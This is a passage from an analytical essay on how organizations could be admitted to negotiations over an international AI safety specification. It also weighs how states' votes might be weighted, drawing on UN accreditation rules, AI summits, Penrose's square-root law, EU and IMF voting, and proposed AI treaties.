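The same resolution contains a better rule, which applies to UN conferences. Staff screen the applications, and states have 14 days to comment. If the conference's preparatory committee doesn't decide within 24 hours of taking up the staff's recommendations, the organization gets interim accreditation. A government that wants to keep a group out therefore has to get the preparatory committee to decide against it, whereas in the 19-state committee it can keep the group out just by continuing to ask questions.

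### Three other ways to admit organizations

The simplest alternative is open registration, in which the organizers check each organization's papers and admit any that has the right ones. This is fast and gives a hostile government few chances to interfere, but the organizers may learn very little about whom a group represents.

A second method is to let civil society organize itself. The best-known example is the Committee on World Food Security, a UN forum. When governments reformed it in 2009, they invited civil-society groups to set up their own body, now called the Civil Society and Indigenous Peoples' Mechanism. It has 11 constituencies, which include small farmers, fishers, farm workers, consumers and Indigenous peoples. Professional non-governmental organizations are only one of the 11, so they can't easily speak for everyone else. Companies have a separate mechanism. Both mechanisms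 can join discussions and help prepare decisions, but only governments make them.

The advantage of this method is that fishers can tell much better than a diplomat whether a fishers' union has fishers as members. The disadvantage is that groups already inside can keep out rivals. A farmers' association that supports genetically modified crops might struggle to be heard if most other farmers' groups oppose them.

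A third possibility is to draw lots among the organizations that meet some basic criteria. No government or coordinator could then choose its allies. But a simple lottery is easy to cheat. Suppose 100 organizations apply for ten seats. If a company founds another 100 groups and they all qualify, it can expect to win about five seats. The organizers could limit this kind of cheating by giving each constituency one seat and drawing lots within it. If all 100 false groups posed as patients' associations, they could then win at most one seat.

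### Front groups, travel budgets and copies

None of these methods deals with every problem:

| Problem | Committee of states | Open registration | Self-organised constituencies | Lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-run groups | Friendly states can help them in | Get in with the right papers | Other members may recognise them | Get in if they meet the criteria |
| Industry-funded groups | Must disclose donors | Get in with the right papers | Easier to exclude if companies have their own section | Get in if they meet the criteria |
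| Unequal travel budgets | Applicants must go to New York to answer questions in person | Richer groups can send more people | Groups can share the cost of a few delegates | Organizers can pay for the few who win |
| Many groups with one view | All can get status | All can get in | They share a constituency's places | More entries win more seats |

Industry-funded groups can be especially hard to recognise because they may have real members. In 2000, experts appointed by the World Health Organization reported that tobacco companies had used the International Tobacco Growers' Association as a front. The association presented itself as the voice of farmers in poor countries. The farmers were real and had an interest in selling tobacco, but the companies funded and directed the lobbying.

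Payments made openly can have a similar effect. Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021) warns that governments and civil-society groups are unlikely to depart much from a company's interests if it pays for them to take part. A meeting can then look diverse even though many participants argue for the same position.

Carnegie Council also points out that invitations tend to go to large international organizations with offices in capital cities, which may know less about local conditions than local groups do. Local groups often can't afford to come even if they are invited. Applicants can answer the UN committee's questions in person only in New York, during an hour or so at the end of each session. On 5 February 2026 the committee finished early and cancelled this question period, after some small groups had made the journey. The Vienna NGO Committee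 on Drugs and 125 other organizations wrote to the UN in March to ask for a faster, fairer and more transparent procedure, as IDPC's *NGOs call for fairer ECOSOC accreditation process* (2026) reports.

Many groups can honestly hold the same view. Five hundred women's groups may ask for the same clause because a great many women want it. Resolution 1996/31 lets groups with similar aims form a joint committee that speaks for all of them. This can be voluntary because organizations don't vote at the Council. If they voted on a safety specification, some rule of this kind would probably have to be compulsory, so that groups couldn't gain votes by splitting.

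### Who could attend the Geneva session

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no power to make rules, used open registration for its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026. According to the UN registration page, a delegate from a charity, university or company had to upload a passport or identity card and a nomination letter on official letterhead, signed by the head of the organization or department. The organizers then reviewed each request. Their list of required documents did not include accounts, a constitution or evidence of members.

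Nobody could attend as an individual. A nurse with strong views about diagnostic AI would have needed a nomination from an organization she belonged to. She could have produced the right documents by founding an organization with two friends and printing letterhead for it.

Organizations could take an active part in the Geneva meeting. The programme included exchanges between governments and other groups, discussions on four themes and side events, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The UN also asked for volunteers to chair the thematic discussions, with a plan to pair a government representative with a non-government one in each (CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit*). Chairs have some influence over who speaks and for how long, so offering these roles to people outside government was a real concession. But governments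 also had their own plenary segments, and the two people who wrote the summary of the session represented states.

There seems to be no public list of organizations that the organizers turned away, so it is hard to tell whether they refused anyone for political reasons. The 19-state committee is more transparent, because outsiders can at least count its deferrals and see which governments asked the questions. It is also unclear which organizations stayed away because of the cost of attending. The UN streamed the meeting, but groups that could only watch online could not reply to a delegate who misdescribed their country.

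Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* says registration arrangements may change from one session to the next. Organizations that spoke in Geneva therefore have no guarantee of the same access in New York in May 2027, when governments are supposed to agree on priorities and may prefer to have fewer outsiders present.

### Access without influence at the AI summits

Governments have also held a series of AI summits, starting at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continuing in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that successive hosts let in more groups without giving them much influence over the results. Few civil-society organizations attended the Bletchley summit. In Paris, they could join working groups but had only restricted access to the main summit.

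The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was much more open. The Indian government set up working groups and accredited events that other organizations ran beforehand, and members of the public could attend. Hickok and colleagues' side event drew more than 400 people. But the organizers didn't admit civil society on the day of the Prime Minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Hickok and colleagues also found little connection between what researchers and campaigners discussed and what governments decided. They blame this partly on the lack of a permanent secretariat, since each new host can change the rules and nobody follows up on the last summit's promises.

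The Indian organizers could fairly reply that they published the working groups' results and gave groups from poorer countries more room than earlier hosts had. The declaration, which more than 90 countries signed, formally recognizes the role of groups outside government. Security might explain why the organizers kept people away from a hall full of heads of state, but not why the side events had so little effect on the declaration, which Hickok and colleagues criticise for failing to address human rights.

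Co-authors Hickok and Pielemeier work for the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, academics and human rights groups, so they know well how these meetings work. Their affiliation also shows how difficult it is to define civil society, because some people would group their organization with the companies.

### Admission rules that outsiders can check

A body that wants to give civil-society groups seats in writing a safety specification could start with four rules. The 20 per cent limit is a suggestion, and another figure might work as well.

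| Rule | Evidence | Who it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The group has been active for at least two years | Dated accounts and reports | Groups founded for the negotiation |
| It gets at most 20 per cent of its income from governments, AI developers and their main owners, and none of them appoints its leaders | Audited accounts, a full list of donors, the rules for choosing directors | Government-run groups and industry fronts |
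| The people it claims to speak for can change its policy or replace its leaders | Minutes of a vote or consultation in the past two years | Groups that consist of little more than a letterhead |
| Applicants with the same main donor or mostly the same directors share one place | A comparison of all applicants' accounts and boards | Copies of a group already admitted |

The organizers could publish every application and decision, with reasons, so that journalists could check whether they had applied the rules evenly. Staff could decide within a fixed time, much as they do for UN conferences, with appeals going to an independent panel. A group still waiting for a decision at the deadline, through no fault of its own, would get in provisionally. Governments could send evidence against an applicant but could not delay the decision by asking more questions. They might still pressure the staff,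 since they pay for the UN.

These rules would exclude some groups that deserve to be heard. People harmed by an AI system last month could not show two years of activity. Many think tanks have no members to consult. An aid charity that depends on government grants would fail the second rule even if it often criticised the governments that fund it. All of these groups could still give evidence without a seat.

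The last rule would be awkward for AI safety groups, many of which depend on one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Some groups that disagree sharply about whether to slow AI development would have to share a place. A softer version could let groups with a common donor apply separately if they had different members and could show that the donor had no say in their policies.

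The rule against government control would have the largest effect in China, where the law generally requires social organizations to have an official sponsor. Most of the large ones would probably not qualify, and the few that did could hardly represent 1.4 billion people. If the organizers relaxed the rule for China, they would also have to admit government-run groups from everywhere else.

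## Whether weighted votes can reconcile people and states

If organizations can't speak for China's 1.4 billion people in negotiations over a safety specification, the Chinese government probably will. With one vote per state, those people would count for no more than the 10,000 in Tuvalu. A natural compromise is to keep states as the voters but give more populous states more votes. The simplest weights are the population figures, although there is an old mathematical argument that these favour large countries too much.

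### Penrose's square root

In 1946, when the United Nations was new, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose argued that a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million (quoted in Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004, *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*). Weights proportional to population would give the larger nation 100 times as many.

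Penrose's reasoning starts inside one country. Suppose its people vote yes or no, and the government then casts the country's vote for the winning side. There are N = 2j + 1 voters, and each is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. One person's vote decides the national result only if the other 2j people split evenly. The probability of that is

$$\binom{2j}{j}\frac{1}{2^{2j}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi j}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

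The first step uses Stirling's approximation for large factorials, and the second replaces j with N/2. Each person in a country four times as large therefore has half the chance of deciding the result, rather than a quarter.

If everyone in Tuvalu votes, each person has about a 1 in 125 chance of deciding the country's vote. In India, with about 1.45 billion people, the chance is about 1 in 48,000. A person's influence on the world vote is this chance multiplied by the chance that their country's vote decides the world result. For an Indian and a Tuvaluan to have equal influence, India's vote must be about 380 times as likely as Tuvalu's to decide the world result. India has about 145,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, and 380 is roughly the square root of that ratio. Weighting votes by population would give India 145,000 times as many votes.

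The argument depends on the fact that a government can't split its vote. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, imagine that 30 million Italians support a proposal and 29 million oppose it, while all 43 million Spaniards oppose it and Malta's half a million people support it. With population weights, Italy and Malta win by 59.5 million to 43 million, although about 72 million people oppose the proposal. With square-root weights, Italy and Malta would still win, by 8.4 to 6.6. Square-root weights only make such results rarer on average, and only if people vote independently.

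The square root lies between the two simpler rules. These shares are calculated from the UN's population projections for 2025:

| Members of the UN | One vote each | Square root of population | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.5% | 4.6% | 18% |
| 7 largest states | 3.6% | 19% | 51% |
| 97 smallest states | 50.3% | 17% | 3.4% |

Square-root weights also reward splitting. If a country breaks into four equal parts, each part gets half the country's original votes, so together they have twice as many as before.

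### Votes that never matter

A state's weight is the number of votes it casts. Its voting power is the probability that those votes decide the result, which can differ greatly from its weight. Gelman and colleagues give the example of four members with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the three larger members can reach a majority of 15 out of 29, and the smallest member's 2 votes never change the result. The three larger members therefore have equal power despite their different weights, and the fourth has none.

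From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the council of the European Economic Community, but its vote could never change the outcome of a decision by qualified majority. Such decisions needed 12 votes, and every other member had an even number (4 or 2), so the other members' votes could never add up to exactly 11.

Penrose's rule is about power, so the designers of a voting system have to choose weights and a threshold that produce the right power. Życzkowski and Słomczyński found that with square-root weights, power matches weight closely if the threshold is near

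$$\frac12+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi M}}$$

where M is the number of states. For the 193 members of the UN, that is about 54 per cent. The formula is an average over many randomly chosen sets of populations, so the best threshold for the real ones could be slightly different. Mismatches like Luxembourg's are much less likely in a body this large. *LS Penrose’s limit theorem* proves for some special cases that as the number of voters grows, the ratio of two members' power approaches the ratio of their weights, provided the threshold is half the total. A club of five AI powers would have to check its arithmetic more carefully.

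### People who vote alike

The main objection to the square-root rule is that people don't vote like independent coin tosses. If they did, nearly every national vote in India would be decided by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, because random differences between individuals almost cancel out in such a large population. Real votes in large countries are rarely that close, because a recession or a scandal can move millions of people in the same direction.

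Gelman and colleagues tested Penrose's assumption that people vote independently, using American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. If it held, the percentage margin in a state with N voters would shrink in proportion to N^−0.5. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16. They found similarly weak effects of size in elections to American legislatures and in European national elections. They then removed the national swing from the presidential results, shuffled congressional districts at random between states, and recalculated the margins. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what Penrose's model predicts. This is strong evidence that the model fails because of shared swings.

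If vote margins don't depend on a country's size, a person's chance of deciding a national vote is inversely proportional to population, and fair weights are proportional to population. Weights proportional to population to the power 0.9 fit the data slightly better, and would give India about 44,000 times as many votes as Tuvalu. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend the 0.9 power because simple proportionality gives similar weights and is easier to explain.

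Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that the assumption isn't exactly true, but reply that correlations vary from case to case and change over time, so a constitution meant to last should ignore them. Gelman and colleagues found much the same pattern in every system they examined, which weakens this reply because it suggests that some general claims about the correlations are possible. A constitution can also treat all voters equally without assuming that every combination of votes is equally likely.

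A tolerated probability of harm is a point on a scale, so the yes-or-no model may seem unsuitable. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) study such decisions in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*. In their model, each government takes the position of its median citizen, and the weighted median of the governments' positions wins. If all citizens are independent, a large country's median is nearly always close to the middle of world opinion, while a small country's varies more. India's government would therefore often hold the deciding position even without extra votes, and the square root of population is again the fair weight.

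But even a slight tendency for compatriots to agree removes this advantage. In the Pew survey of 24 countries, differences between countries accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in people's feelings about AI. With that figure, Kurz and colleagues' formula gives India an advantage of about 1.002 instead of 380, so its votes would have to be almost proportional to its population. The survey question was about AI in daily life, not tolerated risk, but the between-country share would have to be tens of millions of times smaller for India to regain most of its advantage and for square-root weights to be nearly fair.

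*The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) shows that when populations are large and opinion moves together across borders as well as within them, almost any set of weights is close to the best one. Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, reach a similar result when voters everywhere influence one another strongly. Opinion may move together in this way on a clause that bans helping anyone make a pathogen. For more divisive clauses, the evidence favours weights roughly proportional to population.

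All of these models assume that governments follow their people. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) bases each country's weight on how much public support its government's vote implies. If 62 per cent of a country's people agree with the vote and 38 per cent disagree, for example, the surplus is 24 per cent of its population. The country's weight is its average expected surplus. A dictatorship that ignores its people would get less weight than a democracy of the same size, and possibly less than a smaller democracy. This is sensible in theory, but it is hard to imagine a dictator signing a treaty that includes it.

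### Weighted votes in Europe and at the IMF

The European Parliament uses degressive proportionality, under which larger states get more seats but fewer per inhabitant. Germany has 96 members and Malta has 6, so a German member represents more than nine times as many people as a Maltese one. The European Parliament's *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* (2024) acknowledges that this conflicts with electoral equality. It proposes setting each country's seats by the square root of its population, then using EU-wide party lists so that every vote counts equally towards the parties' strength.

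Penrose's argument gives little support to extra seats for small states in a parliament, because members from the same state can vote differently. If 40 per cent of Germans oppose a law, about 40 per cent of German members can vote against it. A better reason for the extra seats is that having six allows Malta to send members of more than one party. Negotiation has also shaped the distribution of seats. A draft report by a European Parliament committee found that the distribution for 2019 to 2024 broke the principle of degressive proportionality in six instances.

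The EU's other legislative chamber, the Council, consists of national ministers and usually requires a double majority. Under the standard rule described in the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, 55 per cent of the states must vote in favour, and they must have at least 65 per cent of the population. When all 27 states take part, at least four are needed to block a law on the population test. Otherwise, Germany, France and Italy could block a law by themselves, since they have about 47 per cent of the EU's people.

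The double majority favours the largest and the smallest states, although it appears to treat people and states equally. Large states gain from the population test and small ones from the test that counts states. Życzkowski and Słomczyński explain that medium-sized states lose influence to both. Penrose warned in 1952 that requiring two votes, one by population and one by state, would tend to favour large countries.

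Votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, depend mainly on each country's quota, the amount it subscribes to the fund. The quota formula gives most weight to the size and openness of the country's economy. Each member also gets the same small number of basic votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. India has about 2.6 per cent, although it has 18 per cent of the world's people. The basic votes help Tuvalu much more than India, which has only about 90 times as many votes as Tuvalu despite its far larger population.

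Quotas at least give the countries that provide most of the money a reason to keep providing it. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s. They would have even more reason to object to quotas for an AI specification, because a poor person can die in a pandemic as easily as a rich one.

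### A majority of states and a majority of people

If the UN's members decided on a specification by the EU Council's rule, at least 107 states with about 5.3 billion people would have to approve it. This would prevent the smallest states from outvoting most of humanity and the seven most populous from deciding alone. A specification could still pass with the support of about a third of the world's people if each government in favour had only a bare majority at home.

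Blocking would be much easier than approving. The 87 smallest states, which together have about 200 million people, or 2.4 per cent of humanity, could block approval. So could India and China with two other large countries.

In the earlier example, three countries must choose between a strict limit on risk and a loose one. The government of A, which has 900 of the 1,000 people, wants the strict limit, while the governments of B and C want the loose one. Neither limit can get a majority of both states and people, so whichever limit is already in force stays. If there is no limit yet, none is adopted.

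A second chamber could represent people more directly than a population test for governments does. Since 2007, Democracy Without Borders and its allies have campaigned for a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly, which would begin as an advisory body. National parliaments could choose its members at first, and voters could elect them directly later. Supporters argue that the General Assembly could create it under Article 22 of the UN Charter, which allows subsidiary bodies. This would avoid the need for a Charter amendment, which any permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

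The main advantage of such a parliament is that it could include a country's opposition. An Indian minority that wanted a strict limit would have its own members, but might have no representation in a vote of governments. If 800 seats were divided by population, though, each would represent about 10 million people. About half the UN's members have fewer people than that, so they would need a special rule guaranteeing each at least one seat. Parliaments controlled by autocrats would send loyal members, so for much of the world the second chamber might just repeat the governments' votes.

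Another possibility is a citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, that writes a specification for states to ratify as a treaty. It would work best if states could only accept or reject the text, because otherwise their diplomats could rewrite the clauses they disliked. The treaty could take effect once enough states had ratified it. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed ratification by at least 55 parties that produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and it took effect in November 2016, less than a year after governments adopted it. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar rule. After the United States refused to ratify it, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. It took effect in 2005, after Russia ratified it and more than seven years after its adoption.

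An AI treaty could weight each state's ratification by population or computing power instead of emissions. Weighting by population would better fit the case for equal treatment, but states with 65 per cent of humanity could ratify the treaty without the countries that build the most powerful systems. Weighting by computing power would ensure that some of these countries joined before the treaty took effect, although the United States could probably block it alone.

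### What deadlock leaves in place

Barberà and Jackson also derive a rule for how large a majority a change should need. If people who oppose a change would on average lose g times as much from it as its supporters would gain, the best threshold is

$$\frac{g}{g+1}$$

If wrongly switching on a dangerous AI system is three times as bad as wrongly leaving a safe one off, approval should need 75 per cent of weighted votes, close to the 73.9 per cent that the EU Council once required. If it is nine times as bad, approval should need 90 per cent.

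This justifies a demanding double majority only if a deadlock leaves the system switched off. In 2026 there is no worldwide specification, and companies run powerful systems under their own rules and the laws of their countries. A deadlock over the first specification would leave that arrangement in place. Countries and companies that prefer it would only have to block one of the two majorities, while those who wanted a limit would have to win both. If failing to restrict AI is nine times as bad as restricting it needlessly, the same formula gives a threshold of 10 per cent for adopting a restriction. Few governments would let a tenth of the votes bind everyone, but the calculation suggests that rules for permitting a system should have a different threshold from rules for restraining one.

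One such arrangement would require majorities of both states and people to permit a system, but let a majority of either suspend it. The first agreement would have to establish that systems may not run without permission, and getting states to accept that would probably be the hardest part. Under that rule, a later deadlock would leave new systems off, so one that could prevent famines might stay off while governments bargain over something else. A group able to suspend a running system could also demand favours for leaving it on.

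*Article III* of the draft AI treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a faster rule for emergencies. When waiting would be a security risk, urgent changes can take effect for thirty days, then lapse unless an executive council approves them. The council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours, after which a simple majority of members present and voting decides.

States may refuse majority voting altogether on matters they consider vital. EU members have pooled more authority than almost any other group of countries, but each still has a veto on subjects including foreign and security policy, enlargement and the long-term budget, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting system*. Many governments would probably want a veto on decisions about powerful AI too.

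### Proposals for AI

Some people have proposed weighted votes for AI, mostly with weights that favour rich countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), explicitly a work in progress, suggests that a group of mostly democratic countries should jointly build AGI. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Votes would depend on equity, with 52 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent shared among the other eight founding members, which would not include India.

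The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to block any decision alone and to pass ordinary ones, which need a simple majority. Major decisions include the constraints on the AI's aims and when to deploy it, so they come close to deciding a safety specification. They would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, though the draft treaty in the note's appendix mentions only the first condition. If all equity carried votes, the United States and the other founders would together have 67 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else.

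Forethought calls the choice of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get some international control. The plan reserves 5 per cent of the equity for countries in good standing, shared in proportion to their population. India would get about 0.9 per cent of the total equity.

An initiative that began in 2024 gives more weight to population. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* proposes an assembly to write an AI treaty, with votes initially weighted by population and gross domestic product (GDP). If the two counted equally, China would have about 17 per cent of the votes, the United States 15 and India 11. To justify the weighting, the proposal cites differences in power between states and the three billion people who are illiterate or have no internet access. Differences in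 power are a realist reason to count GDP. Illiteracy and lack of internet access are a weak reason to give those people's countries fewer votes, since people who can't easily take part themselves depend more on their representatives.

*Harnessing AI*, from the same initiative, takes the American constitutional convention of 1787 as its model. The constitution drafted there needed ratification by nine of the 13 states to take effect, and then applied only to the states that had ratified it. No prominent proposal for AI seems to require majorities of both states and people, even though the EU has used such a rule for over a decade.
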